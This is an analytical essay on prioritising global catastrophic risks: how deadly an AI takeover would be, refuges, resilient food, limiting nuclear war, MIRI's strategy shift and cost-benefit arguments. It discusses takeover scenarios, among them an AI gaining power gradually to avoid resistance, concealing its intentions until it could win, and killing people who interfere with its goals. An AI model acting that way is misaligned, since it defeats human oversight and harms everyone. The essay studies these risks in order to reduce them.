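People now disagree about whether an AI takeover would end humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares "mostly expect" a superintelligence to kill everyone, as they write in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument starts with an AI that doesn't care about people. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's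 light, so a superintelligence that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap for us. He argues that it still wouldn't leave one, just as the billionaire Bernard Arnault wouldn't hand over $77 of his $170 billion if he got nothing he wanted in return.

People also couldn't earn the sunlight by working if an AI could produce more with the same energy. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the same companion, illustrates this with horses. A few survived the arrival of cars because they were still useful, and others because somebody loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect humans to stay useful to a superintelligence, so our survival would depend on whether it cared about us.

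*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that a little care wouldn't be enough, because most ways of caring about people would turn out badly for them. An AI might edit people to suit its other preferences, as humans might edit parasites out of nature. Or it might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful, arguing that a superintelligence that chose to keep humanity would have no reason to do it badly within the resources it set aside.

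Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an indifferent AI with total power would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Yet in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, he puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die on average.

His estimate depends on how little an AI would give up by sparing people. He thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to spare people, either because it cared slightly about them or because somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, would compensate it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be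 enough, perhaps because the AI was impatient or was racing against rivals. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough.

After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt arrives at a 15% chance that industrial growth causes extinction. An active wish to kill people adds about 4%, and killing during the takeover itself about 5%. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects an average of 35% of people to die, so expected deaths are

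0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 51%

The average may combine two very different outcomes. Linch, commenting on Hutchinson's post, thinks a death rate near 35% is implausible and one below 5% or above 95% is more likely. If Linch is right, an AI takeover would seldom resemble the bounded catastrophes that planners prepare for, because it would usually spare or kill nearly everyone.

Readers of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputed the step from an AI caring slightly about humans to its spending a small share of its resources on them. One wrote that somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their budget on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy, and an AI that liked having humans around might like the galaxy much more. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of care that stops people from wanting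 to kill aliens for their resources. He later became a little less optimistic, putting the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at 35% and raising the chance that industrial growth kills most people from 25% to 35%.

Another reader thought that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would kill people to stop them from fighting back. Greenblatt answered that an AI could gain power gradually, and that killing people early might provoke a stronger response.

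If AI disempowers humanity, MacAskill puts the chance that the human species continues beyond 2100 at more than 50%, and maybe 80% or more. All of current civilisation needs only about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so he argues that the species would survive if even a tiny fraction of AIs had any motive for keeping some people alive. Those motives could include concern, nostalgia, promises to human allies, or a wish to experiment on people. His estimate covers only the survival of the species, so it includes futures in which people are kept for experiments.

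These numbers don't all refer to the same event. Greenblatt counts only seizures of power by misaligned AIs and looks 300 years ahead. MacAskill includes cases in which most people feel fine about losing control, which should make survival more likely. Greenblatt also treats someone as dead if an AI drastically changes them without their consent, so he would count as dead some of the edited humans that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, while MacAskill might count the species as surviving.

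The remaining disagreement is mostly about Greenblatt's 85% estimate that an AI would care even a little about humans. A commenter on the Redwood Research version of the post put the chance at no more than 10% to 15%, which would make extinction the likely result. There is little evidence for either figure because nobody has observed a superintelligence's motives.

### What survival would change

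Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely, since humans would lose control of the future either way. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the scale of that loss, writing that confining humanity to a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy even if the people there were happy.

For someone who counts only extinction, priorities depend on whether people survive a catastrophe. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that this century carries a 10% chance of an AI takeover, a 5% chance that a few people use AI to seize permanent control of the world, and a 1% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. Suppose also that a takeover destroys nearly all of the future's value, whether or not people survive it, and that a human tyranny destroys half. Each cell in the table gives the probability of a loss multiplied by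 its size.

| Work on | Extinction only, if every takeover kills everyone | Extinction only, if a quarter of takeovers do | All permanent losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Extreme concentration of power | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Biological defence | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For someone who counts only extinction, misaligned AI falls from ten times as important as biological defence to two and a half times as important. Concentration of power doesn't count at all for this person because, as Hutchinson notes, human rulers usually have a use for living people. If all permanent losses count, misalignment matters as much as before, and concentration of power becomes more important than biological defence. Someone who cared only about the survival of technological civilisation would give no weight to either misalignment or concentration of power, leaving biological defence as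 the only priority.

Work on misalignment could also include saving lives in a takeover that nobody can prevent. Greenblatt suggests that rogue AIs might cause mass deaths in failed attempts to gain power, for example through a pandemic. Vaccines and protective equipment would help against those attacks as well as against human terrorists.

The sharpest conflict is between reducing misalignment and limiting concentrated power. Suppose that putting all advanced AI development under one government would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 8%, but raise the chance of a permanent tyranny from 5% to 10%. Someone who counts only extinction, and expects any takeover to kill everyone, would see a gain of two percentage points and no loss. If they also counted permanent tyranny, and considered it half as bad as extinction, they would weigh that gain against a loss equivalent to 2.5 points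 and should oppose the plan.

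## How the choice between prevention, response and resilience changes

A planner who has picked a hazard still has to decide when to stop it: before it starts, while it is spreading, or after it has reached the whole world. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), call these three layers of defence prevention, response and resilience. A disaster has to get past all three to kill everyone, so

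chance of extinction = chance it starts × chance it then becomes global × chance it then kills everyone

Take an engineered virus with a 10% chance of causing an outbreak. If the outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and a global catastrophe has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction is

10% × 10% × 1% = 0.01%

Halving any of the three factors halves the probability of extinction to 0.005%, so someone who counts only extinction should fund whichever halving costs least. The reduction in expected deaths depends on which factor is halved, because outcomes short of extinction also kill people. In the table, a contained outbreak kills a million people, a global catastrophe with survivors kills 2 billion, and extinction kills 8 billion.

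| Factor halved | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 20.7 million |
| Chance that the outbreak starts (prevention) | 0.005% | 10.3 million |
| Chance that it becomes global (response) | 0.005% | 10.4 million |
| Chance that it kills everyone (resilience) | 0.005% | 20.4 million |

Halving the last factor saves only about 300,000 expected lives, because 99 out of 100 global catastrophes leave survivors anyway.

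Treating a risk as human extinction favours refuges only if they are cheap for the protection they give. If $1 billion of early detection and vaccines halves the chance that the outbreak becomes global, and a $100 million refuge halves the chance that it kills everyone, the refuge is ten times better value for someone who counts only extinction. For someone who counts deaths, the response programme is better value, at about $100 per expected life saved compared with about $330 for the refuge. If the refuge cost $2 billion, it would be worse value on both measures.

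The refuge's advantage is smaller if a catastrophe can cause permanent loss and still leave survivors. If the non-recovery probability (q) is 2%, a global catastrophe has roughly a 3% chance of ending in permanent loss, and the refuge lowers that chance by only half a percentage point. The refuge is then about three times better value than the response programme, rather than ten times, unless it also helps survivors to rebuild.

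A factor close to 100% is usually hard to halve. A large asteroid will cause a global catastrophe if it hits, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting it and on securing food, and very little on response. People have many chances to intervene as an epidemic grows, and acting early is worth far more than acting late. If cases double every week, a three-week delay means eight times as many cases.

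If prevention, response and resilience each have a reasonable chance of working, a large budget should cover all three, because the best projects in each run out as spending rises. A small budget may be best spent entirely on one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores interactions between these layers. For example, travel restrictions might slow an epidemic but also slow the search for a treatment.

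One disaster can also weaken the defences against the next. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there and filled the taxiways. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity might similarly leave governments unable to contain a second one.

### Refuges

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known advocate of refuges. His *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007) assumes that humanity could continue from 100 people living close together, because groups of about 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. Whether a refuge could prevent extinction depends on how much people vary in their ability to survive. If they vary little, a disaster either leaves many people alive or kills everyone, so a few extra survivors rarely matter.

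Hanson estimates the risk of extinction from war by extrapolating from the death tolls of past wars. If people vary little in their ability to survive, he puts the chance of a war that kills everyone at about 1 in 1,000 a year. If they vary a lot, the chance of a war that leaves fewer than 100 people alive is about 1 in 500,000 a year, or 0.02% a century. Refuges are useful in the second case, but even one that always worked could remove only that 0.02% risk. Both estimates also extrapolate far beyond past wars, none of which killed more than a few per cent of humanity.

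Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is more sceptical of refuges. A refuge is useful only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive, and they then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. Many catastrophes would not meet these conditions. A hostile superintelligence would destroy the refuge too, while most smaller disasters would leave plenty of survivors outside it.

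Beckstead found only two cases in which the people in a refuge might plausibly be the sole survivors. One is the use of a set of nuclear bombs encased in cobalt to spread long-lasting radioactivity, though nobody is publicly known to have built such a set. The other is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. To leave no survivors outside the refuge, it would have to reach submarine crews, who can stay underwater for more than 90 days, and over 100 largely uncontacted peoples. Switzerland also already has bunkers for its whole population, stocked with four and a half months of food, and the United States spent billions of dollars during the Cold War on bunkers for its government.

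The better argument for refuges is that they could help survivors rebuild. Uncontacted peoples might survive a pandemic but never build an industrial society. During a famine, a secret refuge could protect its food from looters and from neighbours who wanted to share it so widely that everyone starved. Hanson would staff refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a hundred people can't run an industrial economy. Beckstead thinks such people would survive elsewhere, but accepts that a refuge could keep people, skills and supplies together. He would still rather fund biosecurity, nuclear security and ways to produce food in an emergency.

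Hanson's blog post *Refuge Markets* calls refuges a cheap way to save humanity from the worst disasters. Neither he nor Beckstead estimates what a refuge would cost, so a funder can't use their work to compare refuges with anything else.

A refuge can also be a whole country or region. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* examines China and Western Australia, which were both highly motivated to keep COVID-19 out. This kind of refuge saves millions of lives in an ordinary pandemic and could preserve humanity in an extreme one, so it makes sense under either framing. But it isn't reliable. China struggled to contain the Omicron variant, and Western Australia eventually chose to open its borders. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of where people would be safest, finds that nowhere on Earth is resilient to every global catastrophe. Australia does best, but even it would need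 continued trade.

### Food without sunlight

Dust from a supervolcano or an asteroid could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, as a nuclear winter could. David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), wants governments to prepare foods that need little or no sun, such as mushrooms. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), which he wrote with Sandberg and colleagues, compares spending on these foods with spending on research into the safety of artificial general intelligence. They ran a model many times, varying the uncertain inputs, some of which came from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. In about 98% of the runs, the next dollar did more long-term good if spent on the foods than on the safety research. After $100 million of spending on the foods, that figure fell to about 84%.

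These percentages show how often food came out ahead given the model's structure and the ranges chosen for its inputs, so they don't account for mistakes in that structure. An earlier version from 2018, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, put the figures at about 95% and 60%, while Anders Sandberg's inputs gave about 100% and 80%. The 2018 post also described AI as still extremely important and did not recommend cutting funding for it.

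For someone concerned with permanent loss, the value of resilient food depends on q, the chance that a disaster leads to such a loss. To use invented numbers, if a sun-blocking disaster had a 5% chance of happening, preparations that cut q from 2% to 1% would reduce long-term risk by 0.05 percentage points. If they cut q from 0.2% to 0.1% instead, the reduction would be a tenth as large. So if Rodriguez's optimism about recovery is right, the long-term case for resilient foods such as mushrooms is weaker.

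Someone who judges a programme by the deaths it prevents doesn't need to know q. If the same disaster would starve 2 billion people, and a $100 million programme would save a tenth of them, the programme would save 10 million lives in expectation, at $10 each. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, $1,000 per life would be an excellent result for a charity. The humanitarian argument for resilient food is much more robust than the comparison with AI safety, although Denkenberger and his colleagues gave the comparison more prominence.

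### Limiting a nuclear war that has begun

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, makes a similar argument about nuclear war in *Philanthropy to the right of boom*. It divides nuclear projects by whether they take effect before or after the first weapon explodes. Those that take effect afterwards include hotlines, plans for ending a war, research on keeping a small war small, and food reserves. These projects received at most one-thirtieth of the philanthropic money for nuclear issues, and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment thought the true share was probably lower.

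Total spending on reducing the risks of nuclear war is also small. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge put it at about $32 million a year in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

Founders Pledge argues that most of the harm would come from the largest nuclear wars. If an act of nuclear terrorism would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war a billion, the war is 10,000 times as bad. Preventing the first explosion may fail, and experts can't test their theories about how to prevent it, so a donor should also fund work that would help if they are wrong. Much of this work is response. It makes sense whether nuclear war is treated as an extinction risk or a recoverable catastrophe, because keeping a war small reduces both the expected deaths and the chance of a nuclear winter that nobody survives.

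Many people in the field dislike such work, and the peace movement has long rejected civil defence. Acton told Founders Pledge that people on the left don't want to admit that a nuclear war might be controllable, because that could justify new weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr Strangelove. Another serious objection is that preparing for a nuclear war makes one more likely by making it seem survivable. A programme that cut deaths in a war by 10% would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of war by more than about 11%. Founders Pledge replies that accidents happen whatever leaders believe, and that civil defence might deter an attacker by making an attack's effects less certain. It concedes that the concern is valid, and nobody has good evidence on the size of the effect.

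A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Philanthropy to the right of boom* objected that low past spending is a poor guide to future spending, because resources would pour in once the danger became obvious. This objection applies better to work on food than to work on escalation control, because food stocks would give governments some time to expand production after a war, while a nuclear exchange could end before any new research began. The estimate of one-thirtieth also leaves out government spending. US Strategic Command plans for how a nuclear war might be fought, and Founders Pledge could not find out how much it spends.

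Little of the money has gone to the work Founders Pledge considers most urgent. The grants it confidently classed as taking effect after the first explosion total about $13.5 million. Nearly $8 million of this paid for research at Rutgers University on the effects of nuclear conflict, mostly on the climate, and about $4.5 million went to emergency food. Only $400,000 went to research on controlling escalation. A later guide from Founders Pledge prioritizes escalation control, limiting wars and ending them. In 2026, Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* still listed these subjects under "other areas we consider".

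### When there is no second chance

Societies usually make dangerous technology safer by letting it fail, finding out why and changing the rules, but they couldn't do this after human extinction. Hanson points out that people can't use track records to judge promises about very rare disasters, such as an engineer's promise that a dike will fail only once a century or a police promise to keep order during a social collapse.

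Experience with small disasters can also mislead us about large ones. The usual advice for a small fire in a tall building is to stay put until told to move, which proved disastrous at the World Trade Center. In Hanson's more worrying example, nuclear weapons may discourage small wars but make large ones more likely, so decades without a major war could make a dangerous policy look successful.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that insurance could make companies bear the expected cost of accidents, but this would not work for extinction. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs $1 billion, and a 0.001% chance of one that kills everyone. An insurer would charge at least $10 million a year for the ordinary accident and nothing for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The premium would give the laboratory a financial reason to prevent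 the ordinary accident but not extinction. Betting markets on extinction also fail, because nobody would be left to collect. Hanson suggested selling tickets to refuges instead, since people would pay more for a ticket if they thought a disaster was coming.

Planners can test parts of a defence. Hanson proposes isolating people near a refuge for long periods to see whether they can return to a simple, sustainable life. Officials can study false alarms, and hospitals can rehearse for an epidemic. These tests can reveal broken equipment and bad plans, but they can't show how people would behave if the world were ending. Planners therefore have more reason to act before the evidence is conclusive when the risk is extinction. For a recoverable catastrophe, they can more reasonably begin with cheap measures and correct them later.

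### Warning shots

A smaller disaster might give humanity the practice it lacks and lead it to prepare for a larger one. Beckstead's GiveWell post gives two reasons to doubt this. The lessons tend to be specific to the hazard that struck, and hundreds of millions of deaths would be an extremely heavy loss to suffer for them. People often cite the 1918 influenza pandemic when arguing for better biosecurity, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons.

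Soeren Mindermann replied in the comments that influenza was a poor test because it wasn't a failure of global coordination. He suggested that a disaster caused by such a failure might teach governments to cooperate on other dangers. Beckstead answered that coordination failures had helped cause many devastating wars, and that those wars didn't seem to have made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

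A few historical examples can't settle the matter, but Beckstead's answer is more convincing. Mindermann needs a case in which one kind of disaster made people much safer from another, and he doesn't offer one. Beckstead's examples also don't show how well warnings work for the same hazard, since people can cite the 1918 pandemic when arguing for biosecurity without funding it.

If a catastrophe with survivors has a 2% chance of causing a permanent loss, and the warning it gives halves the remaining risk from that hazard, it improves humanity's long-term prospects only if the remaining risk was above 4% beforehand. None of the tournament's median extinction forecasts for a single hazard was that high. Ord's estimate for AI was 10%, so a warning about AI is the most likely to outweigh the added risk of permanent loss. This calculation leaves out the deaths, which almost anyone would weigh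 heavily.

A laboratory leak that killed fifty people could be nearly as instructive as a warning that killed hundreds of millions, and it would have almost no effect on q. But nobody can count on getting a small warning. An AI system that concealed its intentions until it could win would give no warning, and a virus with a long incubation period could spread around the world before anyone noticed. Waiting for a warning is therefore reasonable only for hazards that usually cause small disasters before large ones.

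### Restricting AI or preparing for it

AI policy involves a similar choice. One approach is to restrict who can build dangerous systems, through licences, export controls or the global halt that MIRI wants. The other is to let the technology spread and make society better at coping with the harm.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the second approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and with people still in control. They think restrictions would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread. They also think restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies. If thousands of products then relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all. They want governments to build resilience instead. They use the word for coping with harm of any size,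 so it covers much of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call response. For example, a model asked to write a polite email can't tell whether the sender is a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on email filters than on training the model to refuse.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project replied that people were already adopting AI much faster than this view implies, including for serious work such as medicine. Later that year, members of the two camps agreed in a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether such AI will arrive soon.

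The three layers help explain why the forecast leads to such different policies. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' example, an unforeseen leap in ability produces an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. There would be little time to respond, and the agent could seek out anyone in a refuge. The chances that response and resilience fail are therefore both close to 100%, so nearly all the useful work is in prevention. If the danger comes instead from criminals using widely available systems to attack computer networks, there is no hope of preventing every attack, but software patches and backup systems can keep most attacks from becoming disasters.

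Someone who is unsure which forecast is right can compare the two policies. Say that restriction saves 5% of the future's value if uncontrollable superintelligence is a real prospect, and loses 0.5% through concentrated power and weaker defences if AI is normal. Say also that resilience saves 0.5% either way. If p is the probability that such a superintelligence is a real prospect, restriction is the better policy when

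5p − 0.5(1 − p) > 0.5

which means that p must be above about 18%. If restriction would instead lose 2% in a normal world, p must be above about 36%. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the calculation and still oppose restriction, because they consider the danger unlikely and the cost of concentrated power high.

A government can patch software and stockpile vaccines while also requiring licences for the largest AI systems. Resilience and prevention conflict most directly over whether companies may publish their models for anyone to download and modify. Publication gives defenders everywhere better tools and makes society less dependent on a few companies, but nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

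## When the framing favours advocacy over direct work

Licences and halts have no effect until governments adopt them. People who favour restriction must therefore decide how to divide their effort between persuading governments and directly making the technology safer. The framing of the risk can change that decision when several organisations are building the same dangerous technology.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose five companies are developing advanced AI and each has an 80% chance of doing it safely. A donor can fund direct work at one company, which raises that company's chance to 90%. The same money could instead pay for a campaign for a rule that would raise all five to 90%. If a single failure kills everyone, humanity survives only if all five succeed:

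chance of survival now = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

with direct work at one company = 0.8⁴ × 0.9 ≈ 0.37

with the rule = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Direct work adds 0.04 and the rule adds 0.26, so the campaign is the better choice if it has more than about a 16% chance of success.

Suppose instead that each failure causes a bounded catastrophe and the harms add up. The donor expects one failure among the five companies. Direct work prevents a tenth of a failure on average and the rule prevents half of one, so the campaign needs a 20% chance of success to match direct work. The campaign needs a lower chance under the extinction framing because making one company safer achieves little while the other four can still kill everyone.

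The difference between 16% and 20% is small. Most of the case for the campaign comes from the number of companies, which matters under both framings. The framing matters more when the companies are more dangerous. If each company starts with a 50% chance of being safe, the campaign needs only about a 4% chance of success under the total-end framing, but still needs 20% if harms add up.

The example assumes that the companies fail independently, that a failed campaign does no harm, and that direct work helps only the company where it takes place. The table changes one assumption at a time.

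| Change to the example | Success needed if one failure is a total end | Success needed if harms add up |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16% | 20% |
| The rule doesn't reach one of the five companies | 21% | 25% |
| A failed campaign lowers every company's chance to 78% | 26% | 33% |
| The direct work has a 30% chance of spreading to all five | 41% | 44% |
| One safe company is enough to prevent extinction | 52% | 20% |

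The result reverses in the last row. If the first safe AI system could protect humanity from all the unsafe ones, someone who feared extinction would have more reason than anyone else to prefer direct work. The same is true if only the first company to build superintelligence matters and the donor knows which company that will be. Direct work at that company would reduce the chance of extinction as much as the rule would, so campaigning for the rule would be as effective only if the campaign were certain to succeed.

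### MIRI's change of strategy

Fear of extinction doesn't automatically lead to advocacy. MIRI turned to the alignment problem in about 2003 and spent much of the next two decades on technical research. Its founders had started in 2000 wanting to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. After Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, MIRI built a community of people interested in existential risk, then worked on the theory of intelligent agents, and in 2017 began a more engineering-heavy research programme. By December 2020, Soares had concluded that this programme had "largely failed".

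MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that "our new top priority is broad public communication and policy change". The newsletter explained that MIRI changed its strategy because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

MIRI explains in its longer strategy update why it changed its mind. It had once put more hope in alignment itself providing a way to stop dangerous AI from spreading, which resembles the last row of the table. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proved more capable than some of its staff had expected, and the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously than those staff had thought they would. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader,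 opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

MIRI wrote that the policy efforts in its new plan "seem very unlikely to save us" but that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". This reasoning depends on framing the risk as extinction. If everyone dies unless somebody succeeds completely, a 5% chance of a halt is better than a 1% chance of solving alignment in time. Someone who expected survivable accidents would also value partial progress in technical research, because preventing each accident would save lives even if nobody solved the whole problem.

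Duleba (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less will prevent humanity's destruction. A worldwide shutdown fits the example too, since a rule that misses one company in five loses a quarter of its value. If governments won't agree to a shutdown, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later.

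A halt only provides more time, and people at MIRI disagree about how to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human minds first, perhaps by running copies of them on computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. One reader of the strategy update argued that if a halt might be short or fragile, enhancement research should start now so that trained researchers are ready to use the time. Another replied that enhancement technology is many decades away and dangerous AI perhaps only a few years.

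### The case for technical work first

The strategy update included a dissent from a MIRI staff member who accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought research was what MIRI could do better than others in the medium to long term. They expected influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. They also wanted MIRI to work on safety standards, including how a regulator could measure whether a system is dangerous.

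A commenter was harsher, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research, but offered no evidence that researchers would leave. The third row of the table covers this danger. In that case a failed campaign leaves everyone less safe, and the campaign needs a 26% chance of success to be worthwhile.

The staff member's point about standards is more serious. In the example, the rule raises every company to 90% only because somebody already knows how to reach 90%. Without that knowledge, a government would be ordering companies to do something nobody could describe. Direct work therefore has to come before, or at least alongside, any rule that tells developers to build safely. But a government can order a halt without knowing how to align anything, although it still needs ways to check that companies have stopped.

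In practice, MIRI has kept some of both. It published a draft treaty in 2025 to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and later a draft international agreement. In mid-2026, while Soares gave long interviews to British media, MIRI reported six new papers from its technical governance team. The papers support the campaign, so they are closer to what the dissenting staff member wanted than to MIRI's old alignment research.

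### A case that counts only people now alive

An advocate who believes that extinction matters most doesn't have to say so to a finance ministry. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies governments spending far more than they do now, even if future generations don't matter.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which is much closer to extinction than the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity. They mostly use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in that time, or about 1.85% in a decade. With the world population below 9 billion, such a catastrophe would kill at least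 five people in nine. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, which Shulman and Thornley put at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then cost a package of measures for the United States, including vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war and research on AI safety. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To value that cut, they use the "value of a statistical life", the amount that Americans collectively pay for small reductions in risk that together save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million. The calculation runs

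0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives saved on average

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The last step discounts the benefit at 7% a year, assuming all of it arrives at the end of the decade and all the costs come at the start. The package's benefit is well above its cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

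The 0.1-point cut is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the present world and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points. That is about a thirtieth of the decade's risk if the risk is 1.85%, but about a third if the risk is ten times lower, and a cut that large is much harder to believe. The nuclear figure also assumes that any full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, but Shulman expects a war between the United States and Russia to kill fewer, though still billions.

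The argument about pandemics is less fragile because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. The world has seen about one pandemic like COVID-19 each century. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another like it by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

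Others doubt estimates based on the value of a statistical life. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, MacAskill used a figure of $10 million per life to argue that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of everyone in the country dying. Christopher Clay objected that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, so the figure doesn't reflect public feeling. Toby Tremlett added that government departments use it to choose between small projects and that it makes little sense at the scale of extinction.

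No treasury has agreed to pay these sums, but the package would still be worth funding at a much lower value per life if the government counted foreign lives. A 0.1-point cut saves 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. That would be a bargain for a rich government, but a poor use of money for a donor who could save a life for a few thousand dollars through a global health charity, unless the donor funded only the cheapest parts of the package or also counted future generations. The argument from present lives is therefore stronger when advocates address governments than when they address philanthropists.

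### Why they want longtermists to argue this way

Shulman and Thornley think that longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's long-term future, will ask governments for too much if they rely on their own argument. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by people now alive is worth making for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. A government that believed this might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and voters would remove it. Cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, is based largely on what citizens are willing to pay, and US agencies have had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

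They also think longtermists would give up little. Many of the best ways to prevent extinction also save lives soon, and each measure reduces what the next can achieve. In their example, engineered diseases pose a 1% existential risk. Halving the chance of an outbreak cuts that risk by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe cuts it by only another 0.25.

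Nuclear war and refuges are the main exceptions. A government that counts only present lives would spend more than a longtermist on preventing nuclear war, and little or nothing on refuges. Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should persuade citizens to want refuges for moral reasons. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

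They think longtermists should keep to this limit in private as well as in public. An official who quietly pushed for more than citizens were willing to pay for would be disregarding citizens' preferences, and people who suspected this might refuse to give longtermists any power.

### Speaking of extinction or of the future

Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about everyday persuasion in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He complains that advocates often begin by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He thinks people have a more compelling reason to worry if AI might kill them and everyone they know, and they need no unusual philosophy to see it. Starting there also focuses the argument on the question he thinks most important, whether the danger is really that high.

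Alexander doubts that caring about the distant future often changes what people should do. To find a case where it does, he has to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. He doesn't expect to face such a choice in real life. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 present lives, or about $30 million based on what good charities spend to save a life, and thinks that $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more.

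His argument is a better reason to talk about death than to talk about extinction. A disaster that killed half of humanity would give each listener half as much personal reason to worry as one that killed everybody, so someone advocating the prevention of catastrophes short of extinction could make nearly the same argument.

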